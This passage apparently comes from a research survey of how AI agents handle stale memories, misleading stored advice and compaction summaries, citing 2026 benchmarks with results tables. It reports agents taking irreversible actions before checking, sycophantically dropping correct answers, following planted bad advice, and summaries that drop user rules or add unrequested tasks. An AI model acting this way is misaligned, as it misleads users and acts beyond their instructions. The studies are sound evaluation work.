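*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* treats every check as equally demanding, but outside the laboratory the stakes vary from one action to the next. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) argues that nobody can tell from a memory alone whether it needs checking. Its example is an agent about to ship a parcel to a stored address. The address is the same whether the parcel contains routine printed documents or an expensive item, but perhaps only the expensive item justifies a check.

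Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that an address in an agent's memory is out of date, and confirming it costs 50 cents. If misdirected documents cost $5 to replace, the expected loss from not checking is 10 cents, so the agent should send them without checking. If the parcel contains a $1,000 laptop, the expected loss is $20, and the agent should check. The agent could not decide either case from a memory marked "probably current" without also knowing the cost of checking and the cost of a mistake.

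Agents also need to check before they act, because a check made after an irreversible action can only help with later actions. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* cites observations of agents that carried out an irreversible action and only then recognised that they should have declined.

### Evidence beside a conflicting memory

Other researchers gave the model the contrary evidence and measured whether the model used it. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy, when the user's views come from memory. In one of its five tasks, a stored preference conflicts with verified evidence, such as when the user has a favourite laptop but a different laptop has better specifications for the purpose in question.

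The memory software Mem0 did not always retrieve both sides of such a conflict, so Xiang and colleagues could compare cases where it did with cases where it did not. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, answered the questions.

| What Mem0 retrieved | Share of cases | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 3% | 70% |
| Evidence and conflicting memory | 40% | 36% |
| Conflicting memory only | 52% | 6% |

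The fall from 70 to 36 percent suggests that the memory made the model less likely to follow evidence in its context. However, the first row covers only about ten cases, which may have been easier for other reasons. A larger comparison showed a similar drop in a task where a user's preference had changed. Qwen3-8B was right 53 percent of the time when Mem0 retrieved only the new preference (28 percent of cases) and 26 percent of the time when it also retrieved the old one (67 percent of cases).

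A-Mem, another memory system, retrieved both the evidence and the conflicting memory every time, but Qwen3-8B still answered only 26 percent of those questions correctly. The larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 83 percent with the same memory system, so the weakness may be due more to the small model than to memory in general. LightMem and SuperMemory scored below 3 percent with Qwen3-8B, mostly because they failed to retrieve the evidence.

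Xiang and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash "Are you sure?" after it answered. Average accuracy across the tasks fell by 27 points with the full dialogue, 19 with Mem0, 28 with A-Mem and 10 with LightMem. The same question led models to recalculate correctly in Kwon's shopping problems, but the note in those problems listed the prices and left out the wrong total. In MemSyco-Bench, the misleading memory stayed in the prompt and the model received no new information.

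Xiang and colleagues conclude that the question reinforces answers shaped by memory. Their results only partly fit that explanation, because the largest losses, of 22 to 46 points, came in the task where the model was supposed to use the user's preferences. A simpler possibility is that the question made the model abandon good answers as well as bad ones. An instruction to use memory cautiously had the same trade-off as the distrust instructions. It raised accuracy on conflicts by 32 points when the model had the full dialogue, but lowered accuracy on personal recommendations by 13 to 21 points across the memory systems.

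### Stored advice that contradicts the task

A wrong memory can do more damage when an agent has to take many steps. *The Compliance Trap* (Chen, Bai and Yuille, 2026) gave web-browsing agents short pieces of advice, presented as lessons from earlier work. One version pointed towards the goal, and the other recommended something plausible that would fail. In 77 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, five models followed the bad advice on their first step in 63 to 72 percent of cases, as judged by a language model.

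Agents seldom recovered after bad advice from memory led them astray. Chen and colleagues compared each run with one by the same agent without memory. For two Qwen3.5 models, 7 to 15 percent of the runs that diverged after bad advice later rejoined the path taken without memory, compared with 27 to 42 percent of those that diverged after helpful advice.

The 77 tasks were ones where memory had already changed the outcome for at least one of the Qwen models, so they probably exaggerate the damage. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues built 231 new browser tasks with a known correct route and a known trap, and named the collection MemTrapBench. Bad advice that stayed in view throughout reduced success on every model:

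| Model | No memory | With bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12.1% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.9% | 6.9% |

Stronger agents lost more percentage points, as Chen and colleagues stress, but mostly because they started with higher scores. Gemini 3 Flash lost the most points and still finished with the highest success rate.

In one group of tasks that tested revision directly, the web page displayed an explicit correction, but the agent's stored advice was to ignore it. Success fell by 4 to 25 points across the four models. The instruction to ignore the correction makes this a harsher test than an outdated fact would be.

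Good advice raised success by 25 to 31 points on the same tasks, so an agent that refused all advice would lose that gain. On Qwen3.5-27B, a warning to verify before acting recovered 17 of the points lost to bad advice but gave up 11 of the points gained from good advice.

### Valid memories in the wrong place

*MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an unrelated benchmark with the same name. Its 1,050 cases mostly involve memories that were true and useful in their original context. In one case, the model has solved several number puzzles with ordinary arithmetic, and the next puzzle needs a factorial. In another, a user angrily insults the model for recommending adrenaline to a child whose rare condition makes it dangerous. The model then withholds adrenaline from a different, otherwise healthy child who is having a severe allergic reaction. It correctly recommends the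 drug when the history contains the same warning without the insults.

Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Qwen3-30B scored 85 and 82 percent on average without memory, but between 55 and 71 percent with any of five ways of supplying it. Wang and colleagues designed the cases as traps, so these averages do not show that memory is harmful in ordinary use. Their control condition suggests that the trap, rather than memory itself, caused the drop. On a subset of tasks where the rules had changed, the model scored 92 percent without memory, 94 percent with an equally relevant but harmless history, and 31 percent with the trap.

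Looking up the source would not have prevented most of these errors. The record about the first child would have confirmed that adrenaline was unsafe for that child. The model had to keep that episode from influencing its advice about another patient, which is a different skill from noticing that a record is out of date.

### When the facts reverse

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, asked when an outdated memory is worse than none. Let ξ be the probability that retrieval shows the agent an outdated value, and η the probability that the agent then follows it. Following it produces a wrong answer, so outdated memories cost at least ξη in accuracy. If the memories that are still correct add b, the store as a whole does harm when

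ξη > b.

For example, if retrieval returns an old value 60 percent of the time and the agent follows it in half of those cases, the loss is 30 percentage points. Correct memories that add only 20 points would not offset that loss.

Zhou and colleagues simulated a complete reversal, in which the tool that used to work for a task stopped working and another became the right choice. An agent that kept every memory active succeeded 21 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for one with no memory. A system that deactivated a memory after repeated failures reached 95 percent. A system that replaced old entries with new ones also reached only 21 percent, because it saved only successes, so an agent that kept failing with the old tool had no new entry to replace the old one.

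A program, not a language model, chose the actions in these simulations. The results therefore show what happens to an agent that acts on whatever its memory holds, but they provide no evidence about η, which measures how readily a real model would do so.

Zhou and colleagues tested a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on a set of facts from MemoryAgentBench in which later statements contradict earlier ones. It answered 58 percent of single-fact questions correctly when all the statements stayed available and 89 percent when newer statements had replaced the old ones. On questions that require several linked facts, the system scored 4 percent. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026) warns that low scores on this benchmark do not prove that agents cannot update, since they may also come from the choice of questions and the scoring rule.

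### Notes that an event has overtaken

In many real tasks, an event makes a note wrong without stating the new fact. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, built a small file system in which an agent must archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. From time to time, a background process locks or unlocks a file and announces which file it changed, but not whether the file is now locked. The agent can always work this out from the history, which stays in its prompt. The main tests used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B.

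Mouseli and Moayedi selected 75 situations per model in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked. They then announced that the file was now locked. When the models had to act without reasoning first, Qwen3-8B moved the file anyway in 31 cases and Qwen3.5-9B in 17. With the earlier notes removed, Qwen3-8B made this mistake in only 10 cases, so its own outdated note had made the mistake more likely.

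The same notes helped while they remained true. A note that a file was locked reduced Qwen3-8B's wrong moves from 19 to 3 when nothing had changed.

Reasoning immediately before acting made both models more responsive to the switch. Mouseli and Moayedi scored responsiveness by comparing how often the agent moved the file with and without the announcement, where 1 is a perfect response and 0 is no net response. Reasoning raised the score from 0.07 to 0.33 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.11 to 0.31 for Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3-8B still moved the newly locked file in 21 of the 75 cases. In all 21, the same file had been switched before, and the model's reasoning ended in the false conclusion that it was unlocked. In a fresh run, numbering the announcements halved such errors from 26 to 13.

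A model may also act on recent reasoning in its context and ignore the record beside it. Mouseli and Moayedi took pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and gave the model the reasoning it had written for the other history. Qwen3-8B then moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, though it never did so with the reasoning it had written for the locked history. When the reasoning stayed the same, changing the history altered the decision in at most two pairs.

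### Why some corrections work and others fail

The models Nakayashiki tested followed a correcting record almost every time they saw it, while Qwen3-8B usually failed to follow the evidence in MemSyco-Bench. Hu and Ramachandran (2026) best tested what might explain the difference in *The Memory Trust Gap*. They gave four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a current fact from an authoritative source and an outdated note that contradicted it. For example, a calendar entry puts a meeting in Room B, but the note puts it in Room A.

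The three larger models ignored a plain outdated note, and the smallest followed it in 19 percent of cases. The results changed when Hu and Ramachandran made the note misleading, for example with a false date that made it look newer than the calendar. In the most misleading version, the smallest model followed the note in 63 percent of cases and the largest in 100 percent.

Hu and Ramachandran then varied four features independently. A newer date raised reliance on the wrong note by 56 points for the largest model and 26 for the smallest. Removing the label that identified it as a note raised reliance by 23 to 39 points, depending on the model. An official-sounding source raised it by 11 to 14 points, which Kwon's access test could not have detected. Placing the wrong note first made the smallest model more likely to follow it and the two largest less likely.

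The larger models read the dates more accurately, which may be why false dates misled them more. Following the newer of two conflicting entries is usually sensible, so the experiment's design was partly responsible for their error.

Clear marking made a large difference, as these results show:

| Model and situation | Acts on the correct information |
|---|---|
| Six Anthropic and OpenAI models, newer record shown beneath the old one (Nakayashiki) | 97% |
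| Ten further models, same arrangement (Nakayashiki) | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, old and current facts unmarked (Hu and Ramachandran) | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B, each fact marked with its source and date (Hu and Ramachandran) | 95% |
| Qwen3-8B, evidence and user's preference from A-Mem (Xiang and colleagues) | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, same task and memory system (Xiang and colleagues) | 83% |

The two rows from Hu and Ramachandran are the most informative, because the model and the conflict stay the same and only the marking changes. Nakayashiki's archive had similar marking, showing the old record, its status and the record that replaced it. In MemSyco-Bench, the model had to judge whether evidence should override a preference. General advice was a poor substitute for marking, since Hu and Ramachandran's instruction to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes increased reliance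 on the outdated note.

The last two rows show that the choice of model also matters. But greater capability doesn't explain all the results, since a small model can do well with clear marking, as Qwen3-8B did, and the false dates misled larger models more.

A correction is also harder to use when the agent must work out what follows from it. Nakayashiki's newer record explicitly withdrew the prohibition, whereas agents had to infer the new state of the lock from Mouseli and Moayedi's announcements. *STALE* (2026) is a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which new information invalidates an old memory only by implication. It found that models could recognise a memory as outdated and still not apply the update. They did especially badly when one change invalidated several other beliefs, and when the user's question assumed the old fact. The best model scored 55 percent when the benchmark appeared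 in May.

Bad advice may do more harm in longer tasks. Chen and colleagues found that it did almost no damage in tasks of about three steps, but clearly harmed most models' performance in tasks of seven steps or more. The short and long tasks came from different benchmarks, though, so length may not be the only cause.

Some other explanations look weaker. The position of the correction made little difference in Nakayashiki's scenario, and Chen and colleagues found the same damage whether they put the bad advice in the system prompt or below each web page. Models also don't seem to follow text more readily because it is labelled as memory. Hu and Ramachandran presented the same wrong statement either as a document or as a memory. The three smaller models followed the document version more often, and the largest model followed both about equally.

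Nakayashiki's models nearly always respected the prohibition when the record confirmed it, so they did not accept the correction simply because it permitted an action they were already inclined to take. None of these studies ran a more direct test, which would keep Nakayashiki's scenario but remove the archive's status line and place the newer record among unrelated ones, so that the agent had to work out which record was current.

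## Audits of the summaries agents write when their context fills

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers wrote the faulty memory themselves. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) examined summaries that an agent system wrote as it worked. They checked whether anything the agent had observed supported each entry.

### What compaction prompts ask for

A compaction prompt gives a model instructions for summarising an agent's older history. Min and Chen collected 29 of these prompts from the official repositories and documentation of agent systems, including OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenClaw. Twenty-one of the prompts call for decisions or next steps in the summary, with 18 covering what the agent has decided and 17 covering what work remains. The survey omits systems whose developers do not publish the prompt, such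 as Claude Code.

A model that follows such a prompt has to work out where the task stands and what should come next, as well as record what happened. It writes these conclusions into the same text as the observations, and the agent can't tell the two apart.

### Which entries had a source

Min and Chen ran OpenClaw's compaction on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated apps, such as those for messages, notes and payments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna attempted each task three times and also wrote the summaries. The user's instruction and the latest step stayed in the context word for word. When the text between them passed 4,096 tokens, a summary replaced it. Min and Chen chose this very low limit so that compaction would occur within short tasks.

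The runs produced 667 summaries with 26,881 entries. An entry counted as supported if the previous summary or an output from the simulated apps established it. Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text, judged every entry.

| Section of the summary | Entries | No source found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers (IDs, file paths, dates) | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
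| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open tasks | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9% |

The figure for pending requests depends partly on how the audit defines "unsupported". The user's instruction does not count as a source because it remains in the agent's context. But OpenClaw's prompt instructs the summariser to put that instruction first under pending requests, so a faithful copy can count as unsupported. With one copy in each of the 667 summaries, such copies could make up about half of the 1,384 pending requests.

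Jev also tends to miss sources that exist, so Min and Chen describe their percentages as upper bounds. They had language-model annotators check 300 entries, half of them decisions and half open tasks, and resolved the disagreements themselves. Jev found a source for only 64 percent of the entries that had one. The published percentages imply that the annotators found no source for about 18 percent of the sample, whereas Jev found none for about 46 percent. Even if every entry without a source were an open task, only about 35 percent of the open tasks would lack one. The figure of 67.7 percent is therefore probably much too high, although decisions and open tasks still lack a source several times as often as identifiers do.

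### New unsupported entries at each compaction

Only 20.5 percent of the unsupported decisions and open tasks in a summary reappeared in the next one, and 5.3 percent were still there three summaries later. Supported ones disappeared almost as quickly. Even so, the number of unsupported decisions and open tasks per summary fell only slightly, from an average of 4.3 in the first to 3.8 from the third onward, because the summariser kept writing new ones.

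In these runs, it was more common for the summariser to add new unverified conclusions each time it ran than to repeat one from an earlier context, so checking the first summary carefully would not have helped much with the third.

However, the result depends on how Min and Chen matched entries. They counted an entry as carried over only if its wording was identical or at least 90 percent similar, but OpenClaw prompts the summariser to rework the previous summary, not copy it verbatim. A misreading that returned in different words would count as new. It might also count as supported, since the previous summary is an accepted source. Other studies have tracked the content of notes through many rewrites, but this audit did not.

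### The film list

Of the 270 runs, 44 failed. Min and Chen set aside nine of these because the benchmark's own solution to the task was faulty. For the other 35, language-model annotators traced the failed check to the action that caused it. In 29 runs, that action carried out a specific summary entry. The annotators found that 22 of these entries had no support in the apps' outputs, three contradicted the outputs, and four were supported.

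In one task, the user asks the agent to reply to a friend, Leslie, with film titles "as per their request". The agent has a note listing films, but Leslie has asked for only some of them. During compaction, the summariser adds the open task "Send Leslie the comma-separated movie list by text message". This omits Leslie's selection criterion, which made the task difficult, and the agent then sends every title in the note.

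No app had returned an instruction to send the whole list. The agent followed the summary's version of the task even though the user's original wording was still in the context and, as *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) points out, AppWorld lets agents look up earlier information again.

Fifteen of the 29 runs failed this way, with a summary entry that changed the task's meaning when restating it. In five others, the summary added a deliverable the user had not requested. For example, one user asked only for a refund, but the summary added an open task to report the resulting transaction. The agent submitted 8217 as its answer, although the task expected none.

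The figure of 29 in 35 does not mean that summaries caused 83 percent of the failures, because an agent that works mainly from a summary will often carry out its entries when it succeeds, too. Min and Chen give no comparable figure for successful runs. On a separate set of 168 AppWorld tasks, the same model failed 16 percent of the time with its full history and 23 percent with summaries, so compaction accounts for roughly a third of the failures in the runs with summaries. The 35 runs also came from only ten task scenarios, and one scenario produced nine of them.

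### Deleting what has no source

Min and Chen's remedy, Source-Judged Compaction, does not alter the agent or the summariser. After each compaction, a program splits the summary into entries and searches the history that the summary replaced for relevant outputs. Jev estimates the probability that each entry contains information from those outputs or from the previous summary. The program deletes any entry that scores below 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. The agent continues from the shortened summary, which also feeds into the next compaction. Judging costs less than $0.002 per task.

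*Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) found that compaction reduces agents' consistency from run to run more than their ability to solve tasks at all. Min and Chen therefore report the share of tasks that an agent solved in all three runs. They tested agents on AppWorld and on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and email.

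| Benchmark and model | Full history | Ordinary summary | Pruned summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% |

The gains range from 15 of 168 tasks in the first row to two of 95 in the last, and the last gain could easily be chance. Average success across runs rose by 1 to 5 points in three settings and fell by 1 point in the fourth.

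It is unclear why pruning should work, because whether an entry has a source is almost unrelated to whether it is correct. In the annotated sample, 92.2 percent of supported entries were correct, as were 90.6 percent of unsupported ones. One of Min and Chen's examples suggests that pruning may help mainly because it removes paraphrases of an instruction that the agent can still read. A user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The summariser turned this into a decision to omit meditation, so the agent deleted the line and failed in two of three runs. When that entry was pruned, the agent went back to the user's own words, changed the answer for meditation to "no", and succeeded every time.

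If so, the method could do harm in a long conversation, where a user's wishes are spread across messages that compaction has already replaced. Min and Chen have not tested this case, and say earlier user messages would then have to count as a source.

Plans are also difficult to check because no tool output shows what the agent should do next, so a sensible plan can look as unsupported as an invented one. The program deleted between 35 and 72 percent of open tasks, depending on the setting. In one case, it removed a correct note that a text message should go only to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered this restriction from the instruction, but MiniMax-M3 did not and failed in two of three runs. The program also keeps wrong conclusions that cite a real observation.

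The results also depend on the judge. When the summarising model judged its own entries, pruning still helped GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, but in the other three settings it made the agents less reliable than ordinary summaries did. All the tests used OpenClaw's summariser.

### Agents that restart after every action

Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, found that plans were among the most useful things a summary could contain. The most successful summaries contained the task nearly verbatim, the agent's current intentions and next steps, the conditions for finishing, and any facts or file locations those steps required. They describe these summaries as briefs for further work rather than histories of past work.

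In the most extreme test, the agent took one action, updated its brief, and started again in a new context with only the task and the brief. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 70.2 percent of the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified this way, compared with 70.0 percent with its full history. Its score on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 47.2 to 51.8 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by 2.0 points on SWE-bench Verified and 3.3 points on Terminal-Bench. The longest context in a typical task was 7,000 to 9,000 tokens.

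With less frequent compaction, the two models' scores on six benchmarks ranged from 3.7 points below their full-history results to 5.6 above. These results are weaker evidence than the single-action test, because at the looser limits many tasks finished before any compaction. Both models scored slightly lower at every setting on FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Some smaller models did much worse. Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0 to 3.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified at the tightest limit, mostly because its wordy steps left little room for progress between compactions.

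These results contradict Min and Chen's less directly than it may seem. For software tasks, Belcak and colleagues prompted the model to separate observations from unverified ideas and to record whether it had verified each change. A plan in such a brief is less likely to be mistaken for a fact. But they did not test that instruction separately, so its contribution is unknown.

### Notes with and without a checklist

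A short note can also fail because its writer did not know what the reader would need. *The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) describes a shared task list on which an agent leaves a note before a long wait and later resumes from it. While migrating 10, 50 or 200 database tables in a simulated pilot, a small model discovered a setting it had to keep using. It then started a job that would take hours. On resuming, it had to give the job's ID, the number of tables migrated so far, the next table and the setting. The table shows how many of 20 runs got all four right.

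| What the agent had on resuming | 10 tables | 50 tables | 200 tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Note, contents left to the agent | 20 | 15 | 1 |
| Note, with a checklist of the four facts | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| "Waiting for the migration job to finish" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent knew that its reader could not see its conversation. Even so, in 17 of the 19 failures with 200 tables, it left out the number of tables migrated but got everything else right. When it resumed, it left that answer blank instead of guessing.

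The checklist named exactly the facts that the test covered. The pilot therefore shows only that a note can replace a long history when someone knows in advance what matters. The note cut the resuming prompt from 8,308 to 639 tokens with 200 tables, but writing the note and resuming from it cost more in total than rereading the history. A note might save money for an agent that resumes several times.

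### Finishing the task after compaction

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much less favourable results in *CompAct-Bench*. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped one successful run of each task partway through, and had a model compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued from the summary. It finished 56.7 percent of the tasks on average across twelve summarising models, and 68.5 percent with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5.

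Some of the gap between this result and that of Belcak and colleagues comes from the benchmark's design. It includes only tasks that the agent had always solved, so the agent's score could not improve. After the summary, the agent was also allowed no more actions than the original run had used from that point, so a slower route to the right answer counted as a failure. In more than 90 percent of the failures, the agent ran out of actions, often after repeating work or looking up facts that the summary had dropped.

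Other failures occurred when a summary presented an open question as settled. In one search task, the agent had to find a girls' school that merged with a boys' school in the 1990s to form a new school with a Latin name. Just before compaction, it found Emmanuel College in Australia, which had absorbed a girls' school, St Ann's, in 1991. "Emmanuel" is Hebrew, and in the original run the agent kept searching until it found Veritas College in South Africa. One model's summary put Emmanuel College under the heading "Answer Identified", and the agent submitted St Ann's two actions later. Other summaries noted that the name was Hebrew, which led to longer searches, but most of those ended at another wrong school. The two summaries that led to the right answer had kept other possibilities open, although in one of those searches the agent succeeded only because it found a web page that reproduced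 the question.

All twelve summaries also treated the school's location as a gold-rush town, although the question never mentions gold. The agent had introduced the idea in its own search queries.

Chen and colleagues used a model to label such errors across all the failed runs. The model identified an unresolved hypothesis presented as settled in 57 percent of failed runs that ended early and 46 percent of those that ran out of actions. The researchers did not publish the rate for successful runs, so these figures show that the error is common but not how much damage it does.

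A summariser's own reasoning can also help. In another search, the agent had gone through 145 rounds without finding a candidate. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary connected two search results that the agent had never followed up, and marked the connection as unconfirmed. The agent confirmed it in three actions, whereas the original run had needed 49 more. Under Min and Chen's method, a conclusion like this would probably survive, because it rests on real search results.

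### What the successes have in common

How much the summary matters depends largely on whether the agent's progress exists anywhere else. To test this, Chen and colleagues also restarted the agent without a summary, leaving it only the task and, for coding, the files as they stood. The table shows the share of tasks the restarted agent finished, by how far the original run had got.

| Task and starting point | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done |
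|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, no summary | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Coding, with summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |
| Search, no summary | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Search, with summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |

Coding tasks became easier to resume as the work advanced, because more of the solution was already in the files, but searches became harder to resume, because everything the agent had learned was in the history that compaction replaced. The summary added 26 to 27 points at every stage of a search, but nothing early in a coding task. This fits the small but consistent losses Belcak and colleagues found on FRAMES, and their good results on software repair.

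Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, similarly attribute agents' good results after compaction to the design of the benchmarks, in which the goal never changes and the agent's work stays on disk. They varied how early compaction began on three demanding benchmarks, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and found no measurable effect on Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 at replicating research papers when compaction began at 160,000 tokens, compared with about 0.60 at 260,000 or more. Saving the full history to a file that the agent could consult did not improve on ordinary summaries for any model.

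Such benchmarks may therefore make compaction look better than it is in ordinary use. Min and Chen, Belcak and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all kept the original task visible to the agent, but Salle and colleagues used software that replaced it with the summary. One of their benchmarks asks the agent to rebuild an existing program under three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these rules, and the tenth omitted about two.

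In records of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can reread its code to see what it has built, but it can't learn from the code that the user asked it to leave a certain file alone.

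## Studies of notes and lessons rewritten many times

Salle and colleagues found that summaries gradually lost the task's rules over repeated compactions. The model wrote each summary from the previous one, so a rule that had dropped out was unlikely to return. Other researchers have followed notes and lessons through many rewrites to find out how much of the loss comes from the rewriting itself.

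### Two ways to update a summary

Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the records of successive sessions, and nₜ the summary after session t. A running summary follows the rule

nₜ = f(nₜ₋₁, hₜ),

so earlier sessions can affect it only through the previous summary. The alternative is to go back to the whole record each time:

nₜ = f(h₁, h₂, …, hₜ).

The two summaries can have the same length. OpenClaw, the agent system whose summaries Min and Chen audited, uses a running summary.

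In principle, a running summary need not lose any information. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) recounts a result by Beppu and Griffiths about chains of ideal learners who each see part of the evidence. If each learner passes on the exact probability of every hypothesis, the last one knows as much as a single learner who saw all the evidence. Suppose a test fails, and one session's logs favour `round_price` over the tax table as the cause by 3 to 1. The next session's independent logs favour it by 2 to 1. An agent that starts from even odds and reads both sets of logs arrives at 6 to 1, and so does an agent that inherits the 3 to 1 odds and reads only the second set.

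But the result requires a probability for every hypothesis, including those nobody in the chain has thought of yet. If the true cause is a clock setting, the first session's logs may contain a clue that is missing from the odds of 3 to 1.

### Eight lives in a world with hidden rules

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured what ordinary notes lose in such a chain. Liu built 56 small text games, called worlds, whose rules the player must discover. In one of them, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two lamps indicate the right dial settings by being off, dim, bright or blinking, but nothing on the screen explains this. A life ends when the player runs out of moves, breaks a fatal rule or reaches the goal. The score is the number of progress marks earned, from 0 to 5. The next life has the same rules but a different layout, so a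 memorised route is useless.

The rules of every world fit into 300 characters. A reference model given a note of these rules by the world's designer reached the goal in 96 percent of lives, compared with 0.6 percent without one.

In the main condition, eight agents play one life each. Each agent receives a note of up to 300 characters from the previous agent and writes a new one for the next. Liu compared this chain with a single agent that plays all eight lives and keeps its whole history, and with two intermediate conditions. The scores below are averages for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in lives 5 to 8, on the ten worlds where its chain scored furthest below the single agent.

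| Who plays | What the player has from earlier lives | What the note's writer can read | Average marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight agents | A note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| Eight agents | A note | The previous note and every life so far | 3.47 |
| Eight agents | The full record | No note | 4.29 |
| One agent | Its own full history | No note | 4.24 |

The scores in the last two rows are practically equal, so a new agent can use another agent's record as well as it can use its own. Replacing the record with a note lowers the score by 0.82 marks, even when the writer has read everything. When the writer has only the previous note and one life, the score falls by another 1.82 marks, which is 70 percent of the 2.59-mark gap between the ordinary chain and the single agent.

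The same calculation gives 82 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 40 percent for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, which lost about as much from compressing the full record once. The figure for Astra is a little high because fresh copies of Astra with the full record scored about half a mark higher than the single agent. Measured against those copies, the better notes recovered about 60 percent of the loss. Liu also chose these worlds for their large losses, which tends to select runs where the ordinary chain was unlucky. Across all 56 worlds, writing from the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that GPT-6.1 Sol lost, or 61 percent.

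All six models that Liu tested learned less in a chain than as single agents. Passing experience on through notes lost between 19 and 48 percent of what the single agent gained from it. After eight lives, the chains had reached the level that the single agents reached after 2.5 to 4.1 lives. The chains were still improving at the end, so on average the notes slowed learning but did not stop it.

### What happens to a statement from one note to the next

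Liu graded each note by having a model answer multiple-choice questions about a world's rules using only that note, and counted each rule as right, wrong or missing. Min and Chen had matched entries by their wording, but Liu's method can also follow a claim that returns in different words.

| Rule in one note | Same rule in the next note | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Still right | 89% | 87% |
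| Wrong | Still wrong | 60% | 49% |
| Wrong | Corrected | 16% | 20% |
| Missing | Now stated | 14% | 15% |

Wrong statements in the notes were two and a half to four times as likely to be repeated as corrected, and the rest dropped out. In late notes, however, only 4 to 6 percent of the rules were wrong, while about half were right and the rest were missing.

Liu concludes that a chain preserves conclusions well but is poor at reaching them. This overstates how well chains preserve conclusions, because small losses add up. If a rule stated correctly in the first note had an independent 89 percent chance of surviving each rewrite, it would have only a 44 percent chance of surviving seven. When a note correctly states three of a world's six rules, the next writer loses about 0.3 of a rule and adds about 0.4 on average. These gains and losses nearly cancel out, which may be why the notes stopped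 improving once they contained about half the rules.

False claims were more common in the worlds where the chain did worst. In GPT-6.1 Sol's ten worst worlds, false claims made up 18 percent of the content of late notes, and true general rules made up 16 percent. The other 65 percent recorded events specific to one game, which were of little use in a game with a different layout.

### Why going back to the record helps

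In the world with the dials, an agent may see in one life only that a lamp was blinking when an attempt failed. That looks like a coincidence, so a writer limited to 300 characters has no reason to mention it. Five such observations together might reveal what the lamp means, but in an ordinary chain no agent has all five. A writer with the full record can compare them and find a rule that none of the players had worked out.

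Liu's results fit this explanation. On the worlds graded so far, GPT-6.1 Sol's late notes stated 47 percent of the rules correctly when it wrote them from the record and 24 percent when it did not. The chain lost 0.03 marks in worlds that the single agent solved within two lives, but a full mark in worlds that the agent solved after the fourth life or never solved.

Longer notes also helped. The ordinary chain's score rose from 1.65 with 300 characters to 3.83 with 1,500, a little above the 3.47 for short notes written from the record. Liu suggests that a longer note has room for observations as well as conclusions. Instructions made much less difference. Asking the writer to revise the inherited note gave a score of 1.98, and asking for a list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open gave 1.57. Belcak and colleagues had used a similar instruction in their successful briefs for software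 repair, but their agents could also reread the code.

Chains of notes do better when the task depends less on combining evidence. *Handoff Debt* (2026) interrupted coding tasks and handed them over once, and short free-form notes often worked about as well as fuller material. *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (2021) had ten chains of eight people play unfamiliar video games, with two lives each and a written message to the next player. Liu notes that these chains learned about as well as individuals with unlimited lives. However, each person started the same game from its first level, so a message could pass on a route. In a similar experiment with simulated players, *Language and Experience* (2025) found that scores rose over ten generations in every game that the first generation had not already mastered. There were occasional setbacks,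 for instance when a message described one of two workable strategies and steered later players away from the other.

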